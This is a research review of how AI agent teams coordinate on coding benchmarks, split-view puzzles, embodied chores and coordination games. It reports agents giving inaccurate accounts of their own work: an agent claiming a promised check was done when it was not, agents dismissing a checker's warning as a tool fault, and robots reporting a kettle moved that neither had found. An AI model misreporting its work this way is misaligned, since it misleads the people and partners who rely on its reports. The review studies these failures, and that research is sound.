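**Expectation (42%).** An agent clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it weren't. In one run, agent A said it would call a function B was writing, and B said where its code would go. A then wrote its part as though B's code would not exist.

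**Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it done, but the merged code had no such check. Its partner had relied on the claim and had no way to verify it.

**Communication (26%).** The agents didn't exchange the necessary information at all. In one case, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and got no reply.

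These categories correspond fairly well to Klein and colleagues' requirements for joint activity. Wrong expectations are failures of mutual predictability, broken commitments breach the Basic Compact, and unanswered questions leave gaps in common ground. The match isn't exact, since an agent that breaks its commitments also becomes unpredictable.

In the expectation failures, the agent had received the information but didn't use it. This differs from the breakdown that Klein and colleagues consider fundamental, in which one party never had the information that the other assumed it had. On Clark's joint action ladder, these agents received the message but failed to understand it or act on it, so sending more updates wouldn't help much.

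Khatua and colleagues have no category for directability, but it was missing in one of their examples, where neither agent had the authority to stop the other. One agent was adding a pattern to recognise a type of identifier, and warned its partner in capitals not to add the same code. The partner added it anyway and got the pattern wrong. The merged code kept the wrong version, and the tests failed.

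The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that training is partly to blame for wrong expectations. Models learn to distrust claims they can't check, but an agent in a separate workspace has to take its partner's word for what the partner has written. Some distrust seems justified, since commitments account for a third of the failures.

Successful pairs sometimes made agreements so precise that neither agent had to take much on trust. Some divided the work and had both agents confirm the division, which guards against one of them missing an announcement. Others assigned each agent a specific range of lines. In a few runs, one agent proposed alternative plans that each specified what both agents would do, and its partner only had to choose one. These behaviours were rare, and nobody had prompted them.

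Early planning also seemed to help. When an agent sent a plan in the first turn, conflicts occurred in 29% of runs, compared with 52% otherwise. But this is a correlation, and later results suggest the opposite.

### CooperBench with newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 showed much the same gap as the older models. On 47 of the tasks, *Relic* reports 26 successes for a solo agent and 13 for a pair of peers. (Pairs using *Relic*'s own system of enforceable team rules reached 28.)

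In May 2026, the benchmark's maintainers ran GPT-5.5 under several arrangements. In one, the two agents shared a git repository, so each could fetch the other's work. In another, a lead agent and a member shared a task list and a folder, and the lead combined their code and reran the tests before submitting it. The results for 50 pairs come from CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, and those for the full set come from CooperBench (2026).

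| Arrangement (GPT-5.5) | 50 pairs | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 13 (26%) | not reported |
| One agent, both features | 24 (48%) | 362 of 652 (56%) |
| Two agents, shared repository | 28 (56%) | 329 of 645 (51%) |
| Lead and member | 31 (62%) | 390 of 636 (61%) |

When they could only exchange messages, a pair of GPT-5.5 agents still succeeded about half as often as one agent, so a stronger model had not closed the gap by itself. Letting the agents see each other's code removed most or all of the gap, and making one agent responsible for the combined result put the team slightly ahead. But that lead is only about five points on the full set, and repeated runs of the same 50 pairs can differ by about seven points either way, according to a synthesis that CooperBench (2026) published a few days later. In that synthesis, a different agent program running the same model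 got 42% with a shared repository and 56% solo.

Sharing code also created a new way to fail, because agents that kept fetching each other's work could end up with one feature's solution in both copies and lose the other feature. In about a third of the shared-repository pairs, both agents submitted identical code. Agents also still wrote code that merged cleanly but didn't work together. In one set of lead-and-member runs, 22 pairs failed despite merging without conflict, typically because both agents had written the same helper function in different ways.

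The maintainers also checked whether good teamwork habits predicted fewer conflicts, and found the opposite. Conflicts occurred in 81% of GPT-5.5 teams that declared early who owned what, and in 71% of those that didn't. Teams that agreed on an interface or divided up the files also had slightly more conflicts. Agents may well discuss ownership more when they expect a conflict, so these habits don't necessarily cause conflicts. The same reasoning weakens the earlier finding about first-turn plans.

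These percentages may understate what the agents can do. *Relic* excludes 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. Solo agents and pairs face the same broken tasks, so removing those tasks would probably raise both rates and still leave a gap between them.

### ParallACT

In ParallACT, the benchmark by Mediratta and colleagues, two agents work for different developers. Unlike CooperBench agents, who know they have a teammate, these agents don't know that anyone else is there unless the experimenters tell them.

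Each of the 155 tasks begins with a real issue from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of problems from open-source projects. The researchers added a second requirement that another developer might plausibly have. They wrote 27 of the tasks themselves, had GPT-5.6 Sol generate the other 128, and checked every one.

In the 85 contradictory tasks, both requirements change the same code. Each requirement has a reference solution that passes its own tests, but the two solutions fail when software combines them. A third solution shows that one piece of code can satisfy both requirements. For example, Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, has a function that checks whether text is a valid variable name. One developer wants it to reject accented letters and reserved words such as "True". The other wants an option to accept dotted names such as "foo.bar". When two Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked unaware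 of each other, one rewrote the body of the function and the other added the new option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but no automatic merge passed both sets.

In the 70 complementary tasks, one requirement depends on the other. One task concerns Vuls, a program that scans for security flaws. One agent has to make it recognise a certain brand of network switch, and the other has to make it report the right software for whatever hardware it has recognised. Neither change is enough on its own. The two reference solutions work together because they identify the switch in the same way, and agents working separately have to do the same.

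Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The table shows its joint success, meaning the final code satisfied both requirements, and its cost relative to the solo agent. Cost is in tokens, weighted roughly by price.

| Arrangement (Claude Opus 4.8) | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both requirements | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
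| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two agents, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Messages in a shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| The same, with set points for synchronising | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Separate inboxes, with set points for synchronising | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Messages, and each knows the other's requirement | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
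| One agent after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Four alternating turns | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |

With so few tasks, a difference of ten points could easily be chance. Neither awareness nor messages in a shared file produced a gain that the researchers could distinguish from it. Separate inboxes with synchronising points did better than no awareness at all on contradictory tasks, but at nearly twice the cost. (This was also one of many comparisons, so the result is less secure than it looks alone.)

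Six further combinations of agent program and open-weight model, all from 2026, showed the same general pattern. Their average score fell from 60% solo to 19% for unaware pairs on contradictory tasks, and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones. With messages, pairs averaged 24% and 66%, respectively.

Weak programming doesn't explain the gap. In one variant, each agent could run the tests for its own requirement while it worked on its half of a contradictory task. Tested separately, 98% of the agents' solutions passed, but only 38% of pairs satisfied both requirements. A solo agent with both sets of tests satisfied both 98% of the time.

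### What the messages did

The Claude Opus 4.8 agents generally discussed the right things. When their tasks were contradictory, they identified the piece of code where the two requirements met in 88% of conversations and reached a concrete agreement about it in 59%. When the tasks were complementary, the figures were 76% and 74%. These conversations were a marked improvement on the vague and inaccurate messages that Khatua and colleagues found with models a year older.

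Timing was a bigger problem. Most agents sent their first message before they began editing, but recipients read only about one in five messages before making their first edit, and about a third went unread. More than a quarter of messages arrived after the recipient had finished. ParallACT agents have to run a command to check for messages, and they tended to do so only when starting and finishing their work. CooperBench puts messages directly into the recipient's prompt, so some of this delay is due to how ParallACT delivers messages.

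In 61% of the contradictory runs with a concrete agreement, the two sets of changes still conflicted. Both agents might write the agreed design into the same function, but with different variable names or a different order of imports. In some pairs, each agent left the merging to the other. These agents had agreed on what to build but not on who would build it, the reverse of the Jinja case. In 53% of failures on complementary tasks, the changes merged cleanly but were inconsistent in a name, a function's inputs or the form of some data.

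Knowing the partner's requirement made it easier to settle who would do what. With this information, agents assigned the disputed code to one of them in 85% of contradictory runs, and conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those without. In 15% of runs, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew, which solves the task but leaves a single agent doing all the work.

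### Hand-offs and edit history

Of the arrangements that worked, a single hand-off used the fewest tokens. One agent finishes its change, then the other starts from the resulting code. For Claude Opus 4.8, this raised success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54% with almost no extra tokens. The open-weight models went from 19% to 60%, the same as their solo average. The second agent doesn't have to predict its partner or interpret its messages, because the partner's decisions are already in the code. Letting the agents take four alternating turns used many more tokens and brought no clear benefit.

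A hand-off still puts the first agent's work at risk. On contradictory tasks, the second agent removed at least half of the first agent's new lines in 23% of hand-offs. In sequential runs where this happened, the final code met the first requirement 37% of the time, compared with 73% in the other sequential runs.

Mediratta and colleagues found that overwriting doubled, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, when agents could see the edit history, which records who changed what. They had expected the history to make agents more careful with each other's work. When agents alternated turns, one agent removed the other's lines and the other restored them in 39% of runs with the history, compared with 15% without it.

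The transcripts suggest a reason. An agent without the history takes unfamiliar code for part of the program and builds on it. An agent with the history sees that the code is another agent's recent change. It checks the change against its own requirement, finds that the change doesn't meet it, and replaces the code as a failed attempt. The history also makes it easy to restore an earlier version with one command.

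This looks like the problem Klein and colleagues describe, in which people don't know the reason for an instruction. The record showed what the other agent had changed, but the agent reading it didn't know the change was for a different developer. The hand-off prompt may have added to the confusion. It said another agent had already worked in the repository and told the new one to "continue from that state", without mentioning a separate requirement. A sentence explaining whom the earlier change was for might have prevented many of the overwrites, though nobody has tested this.

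Joint success fell less than one might expect from the amount of overwriting. For Claude Opus 4.8, adding the history to a single hand-off changed success from 54% to 50% on contradictory tasks and left it at 77% on complementary ones. The history had a clearer effect on which developer benefited. With the history available, the final code met the first developer's requirement in 80% of contradictory tasks when that developer's agent went last, and in 64% when it went first.

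### How much the comparison shows

A solo agent has both requirements from the start, while each agent in a pair has only one, so the difference in their performance doesn't measure the effect of teamwork alone.

Two ParallACT conditions help to separate these effects. In one, each agent knows its partner's requirement. In the other, a coordinating agent receives both requirements and must delegate each to a separate agent without writing any code itself. With a coordinator, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 58% of contradictory tasks and 77% of complementary ones, but there were too few tasks to distinguish these rates from its solo results. For this model, most of the loss seems to come from requirements that never reached the agent that needed them. On contradictory tasks, the open-weight models did worse in both conditions (48% and 46%) than they did solo (60%), so for them, dividing the work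 itself lowered the success rate.

Both benchmarks consist of tasks chosen because the changes interact. In CooperBench, the reference solutions for every pair of features share at least one file, and ParallACT leaves out contradictory tasks that an automatic merge could solve. The results therefore show how agents cope when their work collides, but not how often it does. The tasks are also small, so a pair can save little time. On the full CooperBench set, GPT-5.5 pairs with a shared repository took a median of 3 minutes 26 seconds, while the solo agent, on a more heavily loaded machine, took 3 minutes 50 seconds. Extra agents can help far more on a project with hundreds of separate problems, like Carlini's compiler before it reached the Linux kernel.

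Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, which they say usually become more productive as they grow, but they didn't give the tasks to pairs of people. Two programmers who had to work in separate copies of the code, without seeing each other's changes or testing the merged result, might also do worse than one. Ordinary development teams merge their work, run the tests and fix what breaks. The GPT-5.5 team with a lead was allowed to do this, and it did better than the solo agent.

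Someone who has both tasks would therefore do better to give them to one agent or have the agents work in turn. Developers who work separately may not have that option, because each knows only their own request, and gathering every request in one place would create a bottleneck. Mediratta and colleagues also argue that taking turns would be impractical for hundreds of agents, since each would have to wait for all the others. Only agents whose changes interact need to wait for each other, but an agent would first have to find out which ones those are. Nothing in either requirement of a ParallACT task indicates that the other exists.

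## Where do conversations between AI agents break down?

In the coding benchmarks, a pair of agents can fail because the programming is hard, because neither agent knows its partner's requirement, or because the two misunderstand each other. Split-view puzzles make the misunderstandings easier to study separately. The experimenters take a puzzle that one agent could solve with all the facts, give half the facts to each of two agents, and let them talk. As a control, they give both halves to a single agent. If that agent solves the puzzle and the pair doesn't, the problem is probably in the conversation, since the pair had the same facts between them.

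### Half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, used this method with six-by-six mazes. They gave each of two agents a copy of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, so that the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and make one move at a time, but they could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns. Another model then extracted the agreed route from the transcript.

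About half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze when they saw the whole map. Roughly a third did significantly worse when a single agent had to combine two half-maps, but almost every model did worse when it had to work with a copy of itself.

In a conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave locations as row then column, without saying so, and the other used column then row. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order, so the agents could agree on both without noticing the problem. But the square that one agent called (1,2) was (2,1) to the other.

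Opening messages differed a lot between models. OpenAI's o3 began by defining a coordinate system, confirming the starting square, asking for the squares it couldn't see and proposing what to do next. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini did little more than explain the symbols on its map. Together, the two models scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer to it.

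When o3 wrote only the opening message and a copy of the weaker model then took over, the results still improved substantially. At that point o3 had seen only half the maze, so it couldn't have given away the solution. Bringing o3 in later helped less, apparently because it tended to imitate the looser style the weaker agents had already adopted.

### The collaboration tax

A maze is only one kind of puzzle. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the method to 32 tasks and tested 11 models. They define the collaboration tax of a model on a task as

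tax = (score of one agent with the whole puzzle) − (score of two copies with half each).

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged each over 50 attempts. The last column is their figure for the tax as a share of the solo score.

| Type of task | Example | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Find a route through a maze | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 44% |
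| Relational | Work out who is whose ancestor | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Constraint | Schedule meetings across time zones | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 15% |

(The last column averages the losses of individual models and tasks, so it doesn't exactly match the other columns.) A single agent can evidently combine two halves easily. Between 80% and 86% of the total loss appears only when different agents hold the halves.

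All 11 models lost the most on spatial tasks and the least on constraint tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the kind of alignment each task needs, such as a shared system of coordinates. The scoring may also contribute. On most route-finding tasks, an answer earns credit only for the moves before its first error, whereas a schedule earns credit for every meeting in a workable slot. One misunderstanding can therefore lower the score much more in a maze than in a scheduling task.

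More capable models lost less of their score when working in pairs. GPT-5 averaged 0.99 alone and 0.93 in a pair, while the weakest models lost about half their solo score. On constraint tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone. The figures for weak models are harder to interpret because the puzzles themselves were hard for some of them. GPT-4o mini scored only 0.58 even when it had all the facts.

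A strong partner partly made up for a weak one. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87 and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.35, but a pair with one of each averaged 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61.

### One failed dialogue in four stages

To find out where the conversations went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a model describe 700 failures in its own words. They sorted the descriptions into 16 themes and grouped these into four stages, drawing on Clark and Brennan's theory of grounding. A failed conversation between two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro illustrates the four stages. The agents had to find a route across a seven-by-seven grid of squares representing a floor plan. Agent 1 could see the left side and the start, and agent 2 could see the right side and the goal.

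1. **Grounded claims.** A claim counts as grounded here if it can be traced to information that one of the agents stated. (This is narrower than grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense.) According to the researchers, neither agent invented any squares.
2. **Questions.** At least one agent should ask the other for a specific fact. Agent 1 asked where the goal was and what the right side looked like.
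3. **Combined views.** Before proposing an answer, an agent should set out what follows from both halves. Agent 2 wrote out a combined map.
4. **Rechecked answers.** The agent that receives a proposal should work through it again before either of them ends the conversation. Agent 2 proposed a route and ended the conversation in the same message, so agent 1 had no chance to do this.

The first move on the route went through a wall. Agent 2's map marked that square as blocked, but a few lines later agent 2 listed it as open. Agent 1 would probably have caught the contradiction by retracing the route.

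Other conversations broke down earlier. In one, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of its own map and reported walls that didn't exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls. In another, two copies of GPT-4o mini spent seven messages taking turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle. Neither asked the other for anything, and they got one of the 12 answers right.

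Two or more of the four stages were missing in 67% of failed conversations. In 13%, the agents went through all four and still failed.

### What a better prompt can fix

Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the agents' prompt, one for each stage. An agent had to cite a source for every quantitative claim, ask its partner a specific question in its second message, and summarize both views before proposing an answer. Before the conversation could end, it also had to check its partner's reasoning by redoing it, because saying "I agree" no longer counted as a check.

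These instructions raised the average score of pairs by 0.079 and closed about 38% of the gap to the solo agent, with a margin of error of 14 points either way. A separate comparison on 31 tasks, in the paper's appendix, shows a smaller rise, from 0.402 to 0.439. Conversations fell from 18 turns to 16 on average, but the agents wrote over 40% more text in total.

The researchers also removed one instruction at a time from the prompt. Removing the instruction to recheck did the most harm overall, leaving a prompt that closed only 10% of the gap, and within each type of task this instruction was the most important or close to it. The researchers conclude that each type of task has its own weak point: rechecking for spatial tasks, grounded claims for relational ones and questions for constraint ones. Their figures suggest instead that rechecking matters across every type, though the margins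 of error are too wide to rank the instructions with confidence.

This experiment is better evidence about causes than the stage labels, which an AI judge assigned. Four experts who labelled 100 of the same conversations often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement ranged from 0.40 on whether claims were grounded to 0.69 on whether the agents had combined their views. The judge's agreement with the experts' majority ranged from 0.51, on rechecking, to 0.73.

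The floor-plan conversation shows why such labels are debatable. One of agent 2's two statements about the blocked square had to be false, so a stricter reader might have placed the failure at the first stage instead of the last. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing teams of agents, also found that different judge models could disagree on the detailed cause of a failure even with identical inputs. The tax doesn't depend on these labels because a fixed program scores the answers, although a model first has to extract them from the conversation.

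### Blaming the checker

Unlike the agents in the floor-plan case, agents in *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) were often told they were wrong, and some dismissed the warning. The study ran 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents, which had to act on what they learned using tools and screenshots.

Pairs of agents succeeded 60.5% of the time on average, but their success varied widely among the four tasks. They found all the differences between two pictures 80% of the time, and filled a small grid with noughts and crosses to match a target 73% of the time. In 55% of attempts, one agent successfully guided the other across a map that only the guide could see. Pairs reproduced a sequence of abstract shapes from one agent's description only 34% of the time.

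In one attempt at the grid task, a checking tool reported that one difference remained. Both agents declared that the grids "perfectly match" and attributed the reported difference to a fault in the tool. Klein and colleagues describe people similarly explaining away evidence that a partner lacks some information. In the grid task, though, both agents held the false belief and confirmed it for each other.

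GPT-4o also served as the judge and listed 1,621 errors in the 400 conversations. Hernandez and Wilson sorted 17.4% of these under grounding, which covers vague, ambiguous or redundant communication. Verification errors, such as declaring success too early, made up 34.7%. These are shares of all errors, including those in conversations that ended well, so they don't mean that poor grounding caused 17.4% of failures.

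| Type of error | Share of all errors | Failed conversations with at least one | Successful conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring feedback | 21.2% | 79% | 22% |
| Grounding | 17.4% | 63% | 42% |
| Verification | 34.7% | 70% | 89% |

Verification errors were more common in successful conversations, perhaps because those agents checked their work more often and so had more chances to make a mistake. Ignoring feedback was a much clearer sign of failure. One pair submitted a sequence of shapes, learned that two were wrong, tried a different sequence, and then resubmitted the first.

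Instructions aimed at these errors raised the success rate to 70.5% over 200 further conversations. This improvement resembles the one Sun and colleagues found, but it comes from a single model released in 2024. PARLEY also reports no result for a single agent with all the information, and some of its failures come from misread screenshots, which would also affect an agent working alone.

### Robots that agreed about a kettle

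False statements do more damage when a partner builds on them. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) placed two simulated robots in a house and gave them chores such as moving objects between rooms. The robots started in different rooms, and each kept its own record of what it had seen. In some runs they couldn't communicate. In others they could send messages, either by using a turn or without using one.

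| Arrangement (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Robots chose the same action | Task success | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 94% | 71% | 0 |
| Messages cost a turn | 1.5% | 53% | 3.8 |
| Free messages | 22% | 41% | 13.4 |

The first column of figures covers moments when both robots were choosing their next action. Talking almost eliminated this duplication but made the robots less likely to finish the job. Success also fell with the two other models tested, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. (The published success rates don't correspond to whole numbers out of the 80 tasks supposedly compared, so their exact size is uncertain.)

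Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the content of the messages. When sending a message used up a turn, 66% of the references to objects and places concerned things neither robot had seen. Only 12% told the partner about something the sender alone had seen. The robots did not invent all of the unseen things, since a robot might reasonably mention a lamp named in its instructions before finding it.

One episode shows how a made-up claim can spread between agents. Two robots had to move an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. The first robot immediately said it had moved the kettle, while the second said it couldn't find one. A step later their accounts had reversed. The second robot said the kettle was in place, and the first said it didn't know where the kettle was. The second then "corrected" the first, which accepted the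 correction.

After failing to find the lamp and the backpack, the two robots agreed to skip them. The second robot finally reported collecting the kettle from the entryway and placing it on a chair, though neither robot had found a kettle. The pair met none of the task's conditions, whereas a silent pair had met 83% of them.

By the usual definition, the robots had common ground about the kettle, because both acted on the belief and assumed the other shared it. But they had no evidence that the belief was true. Each confirmation gave them another reason to continue without adding any information about the house.

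It is plausible but unproven that the robots succeeded less often because they mentioned things they hadn't seen. The measure of shared beliefs fell when they did this, but partly because it added each unseen thing to the recipient's beliefs and not the sender's, which automatically makes the two differ. The experiments didn't include robots that could mention only what they had seen. Another possible explanation is that silent robots benefited from duplicating work. If two of them both go for the lamp, they waste some effort, but the lamp gets moved even if one fails.

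### From failure labels to tests

Researchers had already found similar problems in agent teams built for practical work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied popular frameworks, or software kits for building such teams. They closely read 150 execution records to develop a taxonomy of failures, then used an AI judge to label a collection that grew to more than 1,600. The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles; inadequate checking of results; and misalignment between agents, such as when one withholds information or ignores another's contributions.

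In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tested how often misalignment can be explained as a failure to understand what a partner knows by trying to turn the labelled failures into test questions. They kept a case only if a partner had an identifiable belief, intention, role or piece of knowledge, another agent failed to take it into account, and the record showed what that agent should have done instead. In one of the resulting questions, the right answer is that an agent operating Spotify needs an access token, not the account password.

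They set aside 258 cases in advance because the "partner" was only a program that ran code and had no beliefs to misjudge. Only 39 (16%) of the 242 other cases they examined yielded a usable question. Many failures labelled as misalignment were problems with tools, procedures or system design, and better models of the partner would not have fixed them.

Ishfaq and Melo also tried to train a small model on the 39 questions. The training changed the model so little that its answers were identical before and after, so the experiment can't show whether such training helps.

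Most of these studies used models that developers have since replaced. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examined over 2,500 runs with newer ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private files. The researchers found no case in which an agent checked a partner's factual claim against a source. In many cases the agent may have had no access to the source, but agents also failed to ask questions that would have taken almost no effort.

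Whether agents contacted each other depended mainly on the wording of the task. If the instructions named documents that a partner held, agents asked for them. Otherwise they often ignored the directory of available partners. One agent preparing a legal document listed an expert's report as "not provided", although a partner it had never contacted had it. Lead agents also submitted work before their partners had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. The stronger models of 2026 thus still skipped the second and fourth of Sun and colleagues' stages, at least when nothing in the task prompted them.

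### Do language models have common ground at all?

Some critics would say these failures are to be expected. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that language models have no common ground with the people who use them and only appear to. The argument has three premises:

1. Common ground consists of facts, and a language model has only patterns of words.
2. Common ground is the part of each person's world model that overlaps with the other's, and a language model has no world model.
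3. Models seem to share common ground because people fill in the missing understanding themselves.

The split-view experiments bear most directly on the third premise, because no person takes part in the conversation. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93 on puzzles that neither could solve from its own half. They had to exchange facts and use them correctly, and a program scored the result. If human listeners supplied all the understanding, the two models should have made no progress.

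Models can also use knowledge they share with a particular partner. In a picture-card game described in *Beneath the Surface* (2026), two agents had read the same stories and their opponents hadn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a clue to a picture of a turkey by alluding to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, which only its partner could recognise. The agents knew who had read the stories, so they didn't have to work out what was common ground.

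The first two premises are about what is inside a model, so we can't test them by observing conversations. An agent might do well because it represents its partner's knowledge, or because the relevant facts are in the transcript, which it rereads at every turn. The transcript gives both agents a stable record of what they have said, even if neither model has one internally. Worden also sets a high standard by requiring an explicit representation of common ground whose properties engineers can prove. Agents can't meet that standard by solving mazes, however many they solve.

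Worden says more cautiously that language models "have no stable representation of a common ground". The first robot's behaviour fits this, since it claimed to have moved the kettle and then said it couldn't find one. But people also lose common ground, and the errors of a 2024 model don't show that every language model lacks such a representation. The gains from better prompts also count against the strongest version of the claim, because a prompt adds no new abilities to a model. The agents that improved could already ask and check, but often didn't.

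A better-supported criticism is that models tend to assume common ground instead of building it. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a comparison in which dialogue written by language models was 77.5% less likely than human dialogue to contain grounding acts, such as asking for clarification. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) suggests that training may be responsible, because it rewards models for acting on an instruction immediately. That habit may do little harm when a user has supplied everything the model needs, but it may do more in a split-view puzzle, where each agent starts with only half the information.

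## Can agents predict one another without exchanging messages?

Two drivers who meet on a road can pass each other without communicating because each expects the other to keep to the usual side. If AI agents could form similar expectations, they could avoid many of the conversations that go wrong. Copies of one model seem most likely to manage this, since each could predict the other by working out what it would do in the other's position. In experiments, this has worked for some models and tasks and failed badly for others.

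### Coordination devices

Klein and colleagues, following Clark, describe four devices that help people form matching expectations. In an *agreement*, the parties tell each other what they intend and settle on a plan. A *convention* is a rule or custom that existed before the current activity, while a *precedent* is an expectation that formed during it. *Salience* means that the state of the work makes one next move stand out. For example, when surgeons expose a certain part of the anatomy, everyone on the team may see what has to happen next. Klein and colleagues expect long-practised teams to rely mostly on salience because it takes little talk.

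All four appear in their example of two co-authors arranging a phone call by email. The two agree on two o'clock. By convention, each answers a colleague's message fairly promptly. By precedent, the caller will try the office, where earlier calls took place. Neither mentions which paper they will discuss, because it is the obvious topic.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1960 that salience can help people coordinate even when they have no shared history. Suppose two people each have to name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. The prize is the same either way, so they need an answer that stands out to both of them, which Schelling called a focal point. Similarly, friends who lose each other in New York should go wherever each thinks the other would expect to meet, even if it is neither one's favourite place.

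The philosopher David Lewis used such games in 1969 to explain conventions. English speakers say "dog" and French speakers say "chien" for the same animal. Either word would do, but each speaker has a reason to use the one that others expect. An agreement can also become a convention. In an example from Nova and colleagues, three people agree to meet for lunch at 12:15 on Tuesdays, and eventually they turn up just because each expects the others to.

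Of the four devices, only agreement requires the parties to exchange messages about their plans. A coding agent relies on convention when it looks for a project's instructions in a file called README, and on precedent when it names a function in the style its partner used earlier. Agents from different developers that meet for the first time have no precedents. If there is also no convention for their problem, they have to find something that stands out to both.

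### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied this problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point, and the other is worth 0.9.

Developers often train agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. In this game, self-play settles on one of the nine best levers, and the agent then scores 1 with its copy every time. But nothing in the game distinguishes those nine levers, so a separately trained agent will probably settle on a different one. The chance that the two match is 1/9, so their expected score in cross-play is

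1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11.

If both had chosen the odd lever, they would have scored 0.9. Self-play never finds this solution, because a pair that can already coordinate can score 1 instead. A developer who tested agents only with their own copies would also reject the agent that does best with unfamiliar partners.

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes the practice games. Each player gets its own random relabelling of whatever is interchangeable, so one player's lever 3 may be its partner's lever 7. The habit of always pulling lever 3 now earns a point only one time in nine. The odd lever is still recognisable under any relabelling because it pays a different amount, so two players who choose it always match. In symbols, if π₁ and π₂ are the players' strategies, φ is a random relabelling and J is the score, other-play maximises the average over φ of

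J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Hu and colleagues prove that if one agent uses other-play, its partner can do no better than to use it too. Even an agent that is unsure of its partner should often pick the odd lever. Suppose the partner picks it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the nine others at random. The odd lever then has an expected payoff of 0.9q, and each of the others has an expected payoff of (1 − q)/9, so the odd lever is better when q exceeds about 11%.

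The proof assumes that the players share no labels for the levers. People given levers numbered 1 to 10 might well all choose lever 1 and do better than other-play. AI agents that read a description of their task usually have shared labels, which can help or mislead them.

### Hanabi

Researchers tested these ideas mainly on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to build five stacks of cards for a maximum of 25 points. They can't discuss their plans, so they must work out what each hint implies.

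Agents trained by self-play reached superhuman scores with their usual partners, but partly by using private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". A stranger would think the hint was about blue cards. Other-play discourages these codes by shuffling the colours, which can be done in 120 ways (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). Hu and colleagues' other-play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with separately trained partners, and also with people in preliminary tests.

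One drawback of other-play is that someone has to specify what is interchangeable, which Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out is computationally hard to discover. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, they instead trained agents in levels, each learning to play well with the one below, and got competitive results without a list of symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn the symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling. Agents trained with these symmetries averaged 23.6 points when paired with partners transformed by them.

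*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialised agents now score over 24 with unfamiliar partners. Experienced people score over 20. In another 2026 benchmark, the strongest language models averaged about 15, even with a more lenient scoring rule and software that made deductions about the cards for them. Their scores with other models improved as the models got stronger.

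### Cats, dogs and a light bulb

Hanabi also requires memory and planning, so a low score doesn't prove that agents failed to predict each other. Hayler and colleagues therefore used much simpler games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can signal with a light bulb on Bob's side without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the animal or declines to guess. The pair gains 10 points if he guesses right, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and gains half a point if he declines.

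If the players had agreed that "on" means "cat", they would score 10 every time. The opposite code would work just as well, so strangers have no good reason to expect either one. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Alice thinks Bob will always guess and will read her signal correctly with probability p, the expected score from using the light is 10p − 10(1 − p), which is more than 5 only if p is above 75%.

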